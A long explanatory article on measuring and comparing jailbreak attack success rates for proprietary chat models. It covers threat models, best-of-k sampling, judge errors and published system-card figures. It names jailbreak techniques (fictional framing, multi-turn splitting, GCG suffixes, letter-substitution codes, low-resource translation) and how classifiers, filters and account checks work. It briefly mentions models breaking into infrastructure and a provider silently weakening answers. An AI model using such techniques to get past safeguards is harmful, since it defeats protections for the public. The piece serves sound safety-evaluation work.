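# Comparing attack success rates across proprietary chat models from public documents

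## What an attack success table would have to contain

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok have safeguards meant to stop them from helping people do serious harm, for example by writing malicious software or explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to help anyway. Researchers and AI companies usually report how often jailbreaks work as an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that an attack got the model to answer under a stated procedure.

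A bank choosing a chat model, or a regulator deciding which one to examine first, will want to know which is easiest to jailbreak. An obvious way to compare them is a table with a row for each model, a column for each kind of attack and a percentage success rate in every cell. No public document contains such a table, and trying to specify a single cell helps show why.

### Goals, judges and safeguards

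Every attack has a goal, which is the harmful request before the attacker disguises it, such as "write ransomware." Attacks with that goal could include giving the request to a character in a novel or splitting it over ten innocent-looking messages. An attack that fits in one message is called single-turn, and one that continues over a conversation is called multi-turn. A judge then decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, another AI model, or a simple rule, such as searching the response for refusal phrases.

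Developers of proprietary chat models do not release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so outsiders can use these models only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Much of what the public knows about the models' safety comes from system cards, documents that developers publish with new models.

Developers define jailbreaks slightly differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes them as prompts intended to get around the model's refusal training, and OpenAI runs the tests in that section without its production safeguards. Anthropic describes them as prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, which include access controls, classifiers and offline monitoring as well as training. If a prompt gets the model to write ransomware and a filter then deletes the answer, the attack would count as a success in OpenAI's test but as a failure by Anthropic's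 wording.

System cards also report percentages for two related problems, prompt injection and cheating, but a low rate on either is not evidence of a low jailbreak rate. Prompt injection is an attack on the chain of command. In the direct form, as OpenAI uses the term, a user tries to override the developer's or system's instructions. In the indirect form, a web page or document contains instructions that redirect an AI agent away from what its user asked. The resulting action may be one that safeguards would normally allow, such as forwarding an email. Cheating doesn't require an attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model given very hard or impossible tasks will try to break into the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them.

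### A model and its deployments

A model is a set of weights, but people buy and attack deployments. A deployment is the model as one product offers it on one date, together with its system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message), filters, settings, routing and account checks.

Safeguards can differ greatly between deployments of the same model. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the safeguards in the company's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, differ from those in its coding product Codex. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI models on its cloud, adds default policies that include content filters, blocklists and changes to the prompt. Its customers can configure filters for each deployment and apply for modified ones. The Gemini API has adjustable filters, including one for jailbreak prompts, but according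 to Google's *Safety settings* they are off by default, and only protections against core harms such as child endangerment always apply. Two firms that use Gemini may therefore run systems that differ considerably in how hard they are to attack.

### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks a commercial service for ransomware by presenting the request as a scene from a novel. The exact order of steps varies between services, and some overlap, but a typical sequence is as follows.

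OpenAI says that, for two of its GPT-5.6 models, a high volume of risky-looking cybersecurity or biology requests can trigger additional checks on every request from an account, whatever the subject. It has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more when a user is flagged as high-risk. A tester who sends hundreds of harmful requests from one account may therefore measure stricter safeguards than a new user would encounter. The tester may see a notice or a delay, but a change in the model's own refusal threshold would probably show up only as more refusals.

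An input filter scans the request. On Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, classifiers (AI systems that flag dangerous content) check every user request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, API users who are blocked this way see a "refusal" code and, in most cases, the policy area behind it. Google also returns a code when it blocks a prompt, though the codes listed in its *Safety and content filters* include "other" and "unspecified".

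The request then reaches the model along with the system prompt. The tester writes that prompt in an API test, but the company writes it in a consumer app. Outsiders can read the company's prompt only if the company publishes it, as Anthropic does. The model then answers or refuses. A refusal that comes from the model's training normally arrives as ordinary text with no code attached.

An output filter may act while the model is writing. OpenAI sometimes holds back a streamed answer until a check has finished, and shows nothing if the answer fails. Anthropic's API can stop partway through an answer, and Anthropic tells customers to discard the fragment. An attacker would have no reason to discard it, so a tester needs a rule for scoring unfinished answers.

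A blocked request may also pass to another model. Anthropic's apps do this by default, label the answer with the model that gave it, and stay on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The API does it only if the customer has set it up, and can then keep sending the same conversation to the substitute for about an hour. A multi-turn attack can therefore begin against one model and succeed against another. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, records which model served each response (UK AISI, *Fallbacks*). The same page says that Anthropic's API does not report why the original model declined once a substitute has answered, but Anthropic's own documentation lists a field for the reason, so testers should check the raw response. ChatGPT has had a similar system for sensitive topics. Its head, Nick Turley, said in a statement reproduced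 by Simon Willison (2025) that the system could switch models message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

Testers can see these hand-overs because the developers chose to show them. Under the original system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos, Anthropic could, without notifying the user, limit the model's effectiveness on some requests about building advanced AI, as Willison noted. After researchers complained, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the intervention visible. These requests were not typical jailbreak goals, but an outsider who received a deliberately weakened answer before the change could have mistaken it for the model's best effort.

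Review continues after the model answers. If suspicious cybersecurity activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access for one end user or a whole organisation. The tester sees this only as an error on later requests. A short test may miss it, and then a jailbreak that would have got a real attacker's account suspended looks the same as one that nobody noticed.

### The threat model

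A table that reports an attack success rate must also describe the attack. Security researchers call this description a threat model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly classifies attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), gives the most exact threat model for jailbreaks, which has three parts, (s, D, C).

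The success criterion, s, takes a response and the original goal and returns 1 if an ideal expert would judge the response a success and 0 otherwise. It has to specify what counts as success, because a model can fail to refuse without giving correct, usable instructions. The right criterion depends on the harm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that help with a dangerous activity may have to be accurate before it matters, while a piece of harassment can do damage simply by existing.

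D is the distribution of attackers' goals, meaning which harmful requests they make and how much weight each kind gets. A bank might weight fraud much more heavily than a biosecurity agency would. Neither weighting is wrong, but the same deployment could have a different attack success rate under each.

C stands for the conditions on the attacker. These include whether the attacker can set the system prompt or only type into a chat window, how many tries and how much money they get, whether they have a second AI model to rewrite failed prompts, and whether they can open a new account after a ban.

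With these fixed, and with a given attack and deployment, there is a true attack success rate. For one try per goal it is

α = Pr[s(R, g) = 1], with the goal g drawn from D,

where R is the deployment's response to the attack on g. Nobody can observe α. A tester picks n goals, runs the attack on each, asks a judge J to score the responses, and calculates

ASR = (1/n) × [J(R₁, g₁) + … + J(Rₙ, gₙ)].

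Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial, where doctors count survivors among enrolled patients to estimate survival among patients in general. The estimate can differ from α because n is small, the test goals do not resemble D, or J is sometimes wrong, whereas s is correct by definition. Adding goals from the same source helps only with the first problem. Comparing two deployments means comparing their values of α, so both values must describe the same kind of event and both estimates must be sound. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons fail to meet one of these two requirements.

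### Filling one cell

A usable cell needs the exact model version, since a family name or alias can later refer to a different one. It needs the access channel (app, API or cloud partner) and the date, because developers can change classifiers without renaming the model. It also needs the settings: the system prompt, the temperature (which controls how random the output is), any optional filters, whether hand-over was on, and the account's standing.

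The table would also have to list the goals, with their source and categories, and the attack, with its settings as well as its name. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that most jailbreak methods have adjustable parts, such as the number of conversation rounds, and that success rates vary substantially with them. The table needs the number of tries too, because a one-shot rate counts success on a single try, while a best-of-k rate counts a goal as achieved if any of k tries works. Nguyen and colleagues also ask for a matched baseline, in which the tester sends the plain request as many times as the attack was allowed to try, so that readers can separate the effect of the disguise from the effect of repeated tries.

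Last, the cell needs the judge's version, instructions and threshold for success, some check of the judge's verdicts against human ones, and the sample size. Nguyen and colleagues would add repeat runs of the whole test, since many responses within one run do not show how much the result varies between runs. Their full list includes items, such as numerical precision, that an outside tester of a closed model usually cannot learn, so the date and channel have to stand in for them.

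Here is an invented cell with everything filled in:

| Fact | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Model A, dated release of 1 October 2026 |
| Access channel | Developer's own API |
| Date of test | 9–13 November 2026 |
| Settings | No system prompt; default temperature and filters; hand-over off; new business account, no warnings during the test |
| Goals | 200 published requests, 50 each on fraud, malware, weapons and harassment, all weighted equally |
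| Attack | Multi-turn; a named attacker model writes the messages, up to 8 per conversation; code published |
| Tries | Up to 10 conversations per goal, stopping at the first success; blocked requests and cut-off answers count as failures |
| Judge | Named model and version with published instructions; for harassment, success means abusive text aimed at the target, and for the rest, specific and correct help; agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled responses |
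| Baseline | Plain request, 10 tries: 6 of 200 goals (3%) |
| Result | 46 of 200 goals (23%); 95% confidence interval about 18% to 29%; one complete run |

The interval accounts only for chance in which 200 goals the tester drew, not for the judge's errors or variation between runs. Even so, a reader can tell what happened 23% of the time, and another tester could try to repeat the test.

A second invented cell contains only "Model B: 9%", which isn't enough to tell whether B is safer than Model A. Suppose B's tester also used 200 goals with ten tries at each, never stopped early, and reported the share of attempts that succeeded. Then 9% means 180 successes in 2,000 attempts. Those successes could all fall on 18 goals or be spread over 180, so the share of goals with at least one success, which is the figure comparable to Model A's 23%, could be anywhere from 9% to 90%.

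## How scoring choices change the rate

Published attack success rates often count different things, as the invented figures for Models A and B do. In their position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for a fair comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that both rates describe the same kind of event. A drug trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. The second is measurement validity, which means that both estimates are sound. A trial would fail this condition if its staff often recorded dead patients as alive.

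Much of the evidence on both conditions comes from small or old models that anyone can download, because researchers can sample these thousands of times without losing an account. The percentages don't indicate the rates for chat models on sale in late 2026, but the same arithmetic applies to those models.

### One response against 392

The main example in Chouldechova and colleagues is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues of Meta's Llama 2 13B. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their new jailbreak and 0.31 for an established one called GCG. GCG adds a string of odd-looking characters to the request and improves the string step by step. They ran it for 500 steps on each goal, then generated one response using the last string. Their own method leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings, such as the temperature. They generated eight responses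 for each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed that one.

0.89 is roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, and 0.31 is how often a single response does, so the two figures don't show which attack works better. For a fairer test, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts as well by using the strings from its earlier steps.

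Extra tries can make an enormous difference. Suppose each try at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attack that works once in a hundred tries (p = 0.01) has a 98% success rate if the tester counts the best of 392 independent tries (k = 392).

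In their own tests, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses from Llama 2 13B to each of 100 harmful requests at each combination of settings. The share of responses that succeeded stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings made the output more random.

They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 7B. With 50 tries at each, they succeeded on 0.83 of the requests. The requests came from a study by Chu and colleagues, who had tried 17 jailbreak methods about 50 times per goal. The best method scored 0.88 on this model and most scored below 0.6, but Chu and colleagues had compared them with a single try at each plain request, which scored 0.31. The two teams used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable. The 0.83 was also measured at a temperature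 of 2.0, twice the highest that Huang and colleagues had used.

The effect also appears at a less extreme setting. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. According to the strictest of their three judges, one try per request produced no successes, but 100 tries per request produced at least one success for half of the requests. One author read the answers and put that share at about 42%, by a standard the paper calls subjective.

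The number of responses allowed per goal can also change which attack looks stronger. On another small model, Vicuna 7B, an attack that keeps rewriting the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses, while an attack that wraps the request in nested stories scored 32% with one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both at most five responses, the rewriting attack scored 16% and the nested-story attack 66%. Their change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

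### Why the average chance is not enough

The formula works for one goal. A tester who knows only the average chance of success across all goals can't use it to find the best-of-k rate, because that rate also depends on how the chance of success varies from goal to goal.

Take two models on which a single try succeeds 1% of the time on average. On the first, every goal succeeds 1% of the time, so 100 tries succeed on 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, of goals. On the second, 1% of goals always succeed and the rest never do, so 100 tries succeed on 1% of goals. A one-shot test would rate the two models the same. The correct calculation applies the formula to each goal and then averages:

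best-of-k rate = average over goals g of [1 − (1 − p_g)^k].

The curve flattens as p rises, so variation between goals lowers the average success rate. With an average chance of 1% per try, 100 tries can give a success rate of at most 63%. The same calculation explains the Llama 2 13B result. More randomness hardly changed the average chance of success per try, but it raised the chance for many requests from practically zero to a small one, and 49 tries were enough for some of those requests to succeed.

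Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a similar pattern on a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They compared two attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. One attack randomly changes letters and capitals, and the other uses a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts. The random changes succeeded less often on a single try but had overtaken the trained attack by the 15th. At 1,000 tries, their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained attack. The target model and judge were the same throughout.

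To avoid running 1,000 tries per goal, a tester might run 100, take each goal's success rate as its p, and use the formula to predict the rate at 1,000. Feng and colleagues found that these predictions differed from the real rate by an average of 12.0 percentage points. If all 100 tries at a goal fail, the tester sets its p to zero, but its true chance per try might be one in 500, which would give an attacker an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

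Their alternative is to fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for how the chances vary between goals, and calculate from that. For large k the result is approximately

best-of-k rate ≈ 1 − c / k^b,

where b and c come from the fit. The more goals there are with a chance close to zero, the smaller b is and the more slowly the rate climbs. This cut the average miss to 1.7 points. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the same shape to the goals with the lowest chances. On any one goal, the remaining failures shrink exponentially with more tries, but the average over goals shrinks much more slowly when enough goals have a tiny chance of success.

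The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Attackers can succeed more often than it predicts if they learn from failures, or less often if their accounts attract extra checks.

### The attack's settings

Testers usually report results for a jailbreak at one combination of settings. Maple and colleagues tried many combinations for two attacks, using 100 HarmBench requests and small open models. PAIR uses a second model to rewrite prompts that failed, and they ran nine versions of it against two models. Bijection learning uses examples to teach the target model a letter-substitution code, then sends the request in that code. They ran 36 versions of it against three models.

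For each attack and model, the share of requests on which at least one version worked was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the best version's success rate. On Mistral 7B, for instance, PAIR's best version succeeded on 69% of requests, but at least one version succeeded on 88%. The best version was also much more successful than the average one. Bijection learning's best version succeeded on 81% of requests to Mistral 7B, while the average over all 36 versions was 16%.

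A tester could argue that the best version is the one to report, since a competent attacker would use it. Maple and colleagues agree that it's worth reporting, but point out that a determined attacker would try the others too.

Some of the gap probably comes from the best-of-k effect again. With bijection learning, the best version got one response per request, while the full set got 36. Maple and colleagues don't report what 36 tries at the best version would have achieved. By their definition, the version that scored 81% also left all 26 letters unchanged, so the code disguised nothing. Without a plain-request baseline, readers can't tell how many of those 81 requests Mistral 7B would have answered anyway.

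### Requests that break no rule

Even a well-specified attack can use the wrong requests. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, meant to break the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten "Political Activities" requests against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They concluded that answering one of them would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

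Many of the ten requests ask whether the model can do something without giving it enough detail to do it. One asks for help producing a high volume of social media posts for a political campaign. Llama 3 asked for more information, which is hardly a safety failure. One request in the adult-content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps.

Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 0.80 for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as happening despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. They also note that in some categories the plain requests succeeded 80% to 94% of the time on the first try, which may only mean there was little to refuse. Their close reading covers ten requests in one category, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

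Requests like these can inflate attack success rates and distort comparisons between models. A model that refuses to discuss dating apps gets a lower rate than one that answers, so it looks safer even though it is only more restrictive.

Comparisons between categories have a related problem. A model's rate may be higher for fraud than for weapons only because the fraud requests were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another.

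### When the judge is wrong

The choice of judge can move a rate from nearly everything to nearly nothing. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from an older collection called AdvBench. One attack translates the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and keeps the best of the four results. With 50 requests and three models, there were 150 cases to judge:

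| Judge | Successes out of 150 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule: any answer without a listed refusal phrase | 144 | 96.0% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 94 | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 30B, a language model, following written scoring instructions | 4 | 2.7% |

The attack ranked first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier, but last under Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna answers that a scoring model had selected and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

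Which judge is stricter depends on the attack. On the nested-story attack, Qwen3 counted 56 successes out of 150 and the classifier counted none. Nobody checked Qwen3's verdicts against independent human labels in this study, so 2.7% isn't necessarily the true rate either.

With human labels, a tester can work out how far a judge's errors move the result. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose the true rate is α and the attacker gets one try. Real successes make up α of the responses, and the judge counts a fraction TPR of them. Failures make up the other 1 − α, and the judge counts a fraction FPR of those. So

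expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The error rates below follow from their figures:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B looks much less safe only because the judge labels more of its responses as successful attacks, whether or not the attacks succeeded. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each system wouldn't show this.

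False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If attacks truly succeed on 2% of goals and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the expected reported rate is 6.7%, and most of the reported jailbreaks would be false positives.

To recover the true rate, subtract FPR from both sides of the formula and divide by TPR − FPR:

α = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

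This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 for System A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 for System B. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common something is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. The tester has people label a sample of responses, estimates TPR and FPR from the labels, and reports a confidence interval with the corrected rate.

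The correction is unreliable when the judge barely distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires TPR − FPR to be nonzero, since a judge that flags successes and failures equally often gives no information about α. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable when the difference is small. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, an error of two percentage points in the measured rate becomes an error of 20 points in the estimate of α.

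The formula also covers only one response per goal. When any of k tries can count as a success, the judge has k chances to produce a false positive. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 1% would wrongly count 39.5% of goals as successes over 50 tries, assuming its errors were independent and the model never gave real help. A tester who reports a best-of-50 rate therefore has to check the judge's verdicts on whole goals as well as on single responses.

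The same applies to the invented result for Model A, whose judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 responses. We can't tell from that figure whether the seven errors were false positives or missed successes. If the judge was also wrong on 7% of whole goals, the true rate behind Model A's 23% could be 16% if every error was a false positive, or 30% if every error was a missed success.

### Language, images and human judges

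In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) used human judges. Between October 2025 and January 2026, they tested the commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Mistral's Pixtral Large and Alibaba's Qwen Omni through the developers' APIs. Experienced testers had written 363 harmful scenarios, each with a text-only version and a version with an image, and translators had put them into Mexican Spanish. All the attacks were single-turn.

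Nine American annotators rated the English responses for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, and nine Mexican Spanish speakers rated the Spanish ones, for a total of 52,272 ratings. Any rating above 1 counted as a success, so a "mildly harmful" answer counted as much as an extremely harmful one.

| Model | Success rate in English | Success rate in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
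| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |

Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni were the two most vulnerable models in both languages, with Pixtral Large worse in English and Qwen Omni worse in Spanish. GPT-5 was clearly more vulnerable than Claude in English but about the same in Spanish. In English, adding an image made a clear difference only to Pixtral Large, whose rate fell from 55.4% on text alone to 45.5% with an image.

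Ford and colleagues think the difference between languages comes from the models. Role-play attacks were much less effective in Spanish, while attacks with harmful images were somewhat more effective, and they suggest that safety training relies heavily on feedback about English text. But the judges also changed with the language. Ford and colleagues respond that a stricter or more lenient Spanish panel would have moved every model's rate in the same direction, whereas Qwen Omni's rate rose and Pixtral Large's fell.

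That is evidence against a uniform difference between the panels. But one panel may still have been harsher on one model's style of answer than on another's, as happens to System B in the example above. Having bilingual annotators rate both sets of responses could help settle whether it was.

Results also varied more across scenarios than across models, so a different set of 363 scenarios could have produced quite different rates.

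### Would a shared benchmark and judge solve the problem?

An obvious reply to all this is that everyone should use the same benchmark, meaning a fixed set of goals and rules, and the same judge. That would solve a good deal. If the benchmark also fixes the number of tries, nobody can set the best of 392 against one. A shared judge doesn't even have to be very accurate. If its TPR and FPR are the same for both systems, subtracting one expected rate from the other gives

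rate_A − rate_B = (TPR − FPR) × (α_A − α_B).

If a judge has the same true positive rate and false positive rate on both models, and the true positive rate is higher, the safer model will have the lower expected attack success rate, and the judge's errors will only make the gap look smaller than it is. If the judge's error rates differ between the models, the measured ranking may be wrong.

There is good evidence that a judge's error rate often differs from one model to another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who noticed that two judges frequently misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as a harmful answer but rarely made this mistake on other models. In the same work, a rule-based judge gave an attack a 24% success rate on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. The two judges rank the models in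 opposite orders, and at most one order can be right under any single definition of success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the largest direct test, ran five attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests, collected 6,642 human labels, and compared them with the verdicts of four widely used judges. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many judges did little better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Accuracy also varied with the model. On plain requests, HarmBench's own judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate ranked lowest once the paper removed the estimated false positives.

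These accuracy figures are lower than a typical test would produce, because the researchers labelled only responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This leaves out the plain refusals that judges usually get right. People also labelled whether the model was complying, not whether its instructions would work. But the disputed responses determine an attack success rate, and a judge that handles them differently for different models can reverse a ranking.

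Taking a vote among several judges doesn't reliably help. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous on some requests and still disagreed with the human labels. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, but a benchmark limited to such requests may leave out the harms a buyer cares about.

Using the same attack on every model can also favour one of them. In Maple and colleagues' detailed results, Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.1 8B were tested with the same 100 requests and the same judge. When the letter code left all 26 letters unchanged, Qwen complied more often than Llama in every version of the attack. When it left 18 unchanged, Llama complied more often in five of the six versions and tied in the other. These later differences were small, at most five requests in 100, but the choice of setting would still have changed a benchmark's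 answer about which model was safer.

If a developer trains a model on a public benchmark's requests, the model's attack success rate on that benchmark will fall, but the model may be no harder to jailbreak on new requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers measure a judge's errors separately for each system and each attack, and correct the rates where the errors differ. Labels from one model's responses aren't enough to correct another model's rate. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes, reusing them assumes that the judge behaves the same way on both. Testers of closed models therefore have to collect and label a new set of harmful responses from every service in the table. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excludes closed models, partly because they change without notice and partly because sending harmful material to the services often led to account suspensions.

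## What OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI publish about jailbreaks

Developers can test their own closed models in ways that outsiders can't. They don't risk having their accounts suspended, they can switch the filters on and off, and they know which version they are attacking. Their documents are therefore the natural place to look for an attack success rate for each flagship model.

OpenAI's newest flagship is GPT-6.2 Astra, whose *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) came out on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter review of that card, reports that OpenAI found jailbreak resistance had got worse and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the new models refuse. The percentages below are for the previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Because of that regression, they may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra.

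### OpenAI's 91.5%

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks in at least three documents. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model "significantly more robust" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rates. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives the full results and explains where the prompts came from.

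OpenAI runs these tests without its production safeguards, which it says make a successful jailbreak much harder. Both percentages therefore measure the model alone, and the 91.5% figure is not the share of attacks that ChatGPT or the API would stop.

To build the set, OpenAI told attacker models to write prompts that would jailbreak earlier GPT models. One of the attackers was GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find such prompts. OpenAI then fixed the set and measured how often each model refused to give unsafe help. The card's appendix gives these refusal rates, where higher is better:

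| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

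The cybersecurity figure that OpenAI quoted in *Path to Astra* is the worst of Astra's five and shows the smallest improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's description of the test doesn't include the number of prompts, but the 95% confidence intervals in the table allow an estimate. For a simple percentage, the interval extends on each side by about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the rate and n is the number of prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity rate is 59.0%, with an interval from 53.9% to 64.1%, or 5.1 points each way. Solving for n gives about 360. The other intervals give similar answers, mostly between 350 and 400 prompts per category, assuming one try at each. That is enough to show that Astra's rate on this set is really higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

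This result isn't enough to show how much harder Astra is to jailbreak in general, because OpenAI aimed the prompts at the older models. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each independently fails on a random 10% of 1,000 prompts. If a tester keeps only the 100 prompts that the first model failed on, the first model will refuse none of them and the second will refuse about 90. The second model will look far better only because of how the tester chose the prompts.

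OpenAI's selection was less extreme than this, since GPT-5.6 Sol refused more than half of the cybersecurity prompts. But it refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, so the effect could be large for biology. OpenAI says it expects low scores for the older models, and that these scores don't represent performance on real traffic.

The prompts may also have been unusually easy for Astra. Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had also used to generate training data, so Astra may have learned to resist that attacker's style. The other half came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training. Astra's failure rate on that half would be a better guide to new attacks, but OpenAI publishes only a combined rate. For cybersecurity prompts the combined rate was 8.5%, so the rate on the unfamiliar half could have been as high as 17% if all the failures were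 there.

A determined attacker would also tune prompts to Astra itself. OpenAI did this in a separate exercise with the safeguards on, and found new jailbreaks that led Astra to help develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). OpenAI says it has since added mitigations.

The improvement may still be real. OpenAI also ran a multi-turn test with attackers that it had kept out of training and that it describes as quite different from the ones used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too. This is the best evidence in the card that Astra's training made it more robust in general, and a buyer comparing Astra only with GPT-5.6 Sol could reasonably rely on this result.

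### A different test in each card

Someone who wanted to follow OpenAI's models over a year would have trouble finding one measure that lasted. These are the main jailbreak tests in three of its cards:

| Card | Attacks | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Known jailbreaks added to disallowed requests | Share of responses that don't break OpenAI's policy |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Multi-turn attackers that adapt to the model's answers | Worst-case defender success rate |
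| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | A fixed set of prompts by attacker models, plus adaptive multi-turn attackers | Refusal rate for the fixed set; worst-case defender success rate for the rest |

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the December test as an adaptation of StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark. But OpenAI took the base requests from its own tests of disallowed content and used its own policy graders as judges, so scores on this version aren't comparable with those academic teams get on the original.

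OpenAI also removed the examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe, because scores on the full set were too close to perfect to be useful. Removing them makes every model look worse. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* quotes a score of 0.878 from the card for GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version of the model, meaning 12.2% of its responses were unsafe. OpenAI's description doesn't give the share of examples it removed. If it removed half, the unsafe rate on the full set would be about 6.1%, and if it removed nine-tenths, about 1.2%.

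GPT-5.2 Instant did worse on this test than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI investigated and found that some of the errors were grading mistakes and that the rest seemed to reflect a real decline on some requests for illicit help. It didn't say how many errors were of each kind.

By July, OpenAI had moved to attackers that hold a conversation. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says they can probe, adapt and escalate, using strategies from OpenAI's internal red-teaming, in which staff or automated tools attack a model to find its weaknesses. It measures the worst-case defender success rate, which is the share of scenarios in which the model gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks. This equals 100% minus the best-of-k attack success rate when k equals n. For example, if at least one of 20 attacks works in 30% of scenarios, the worst-case defender success rate is 70%.

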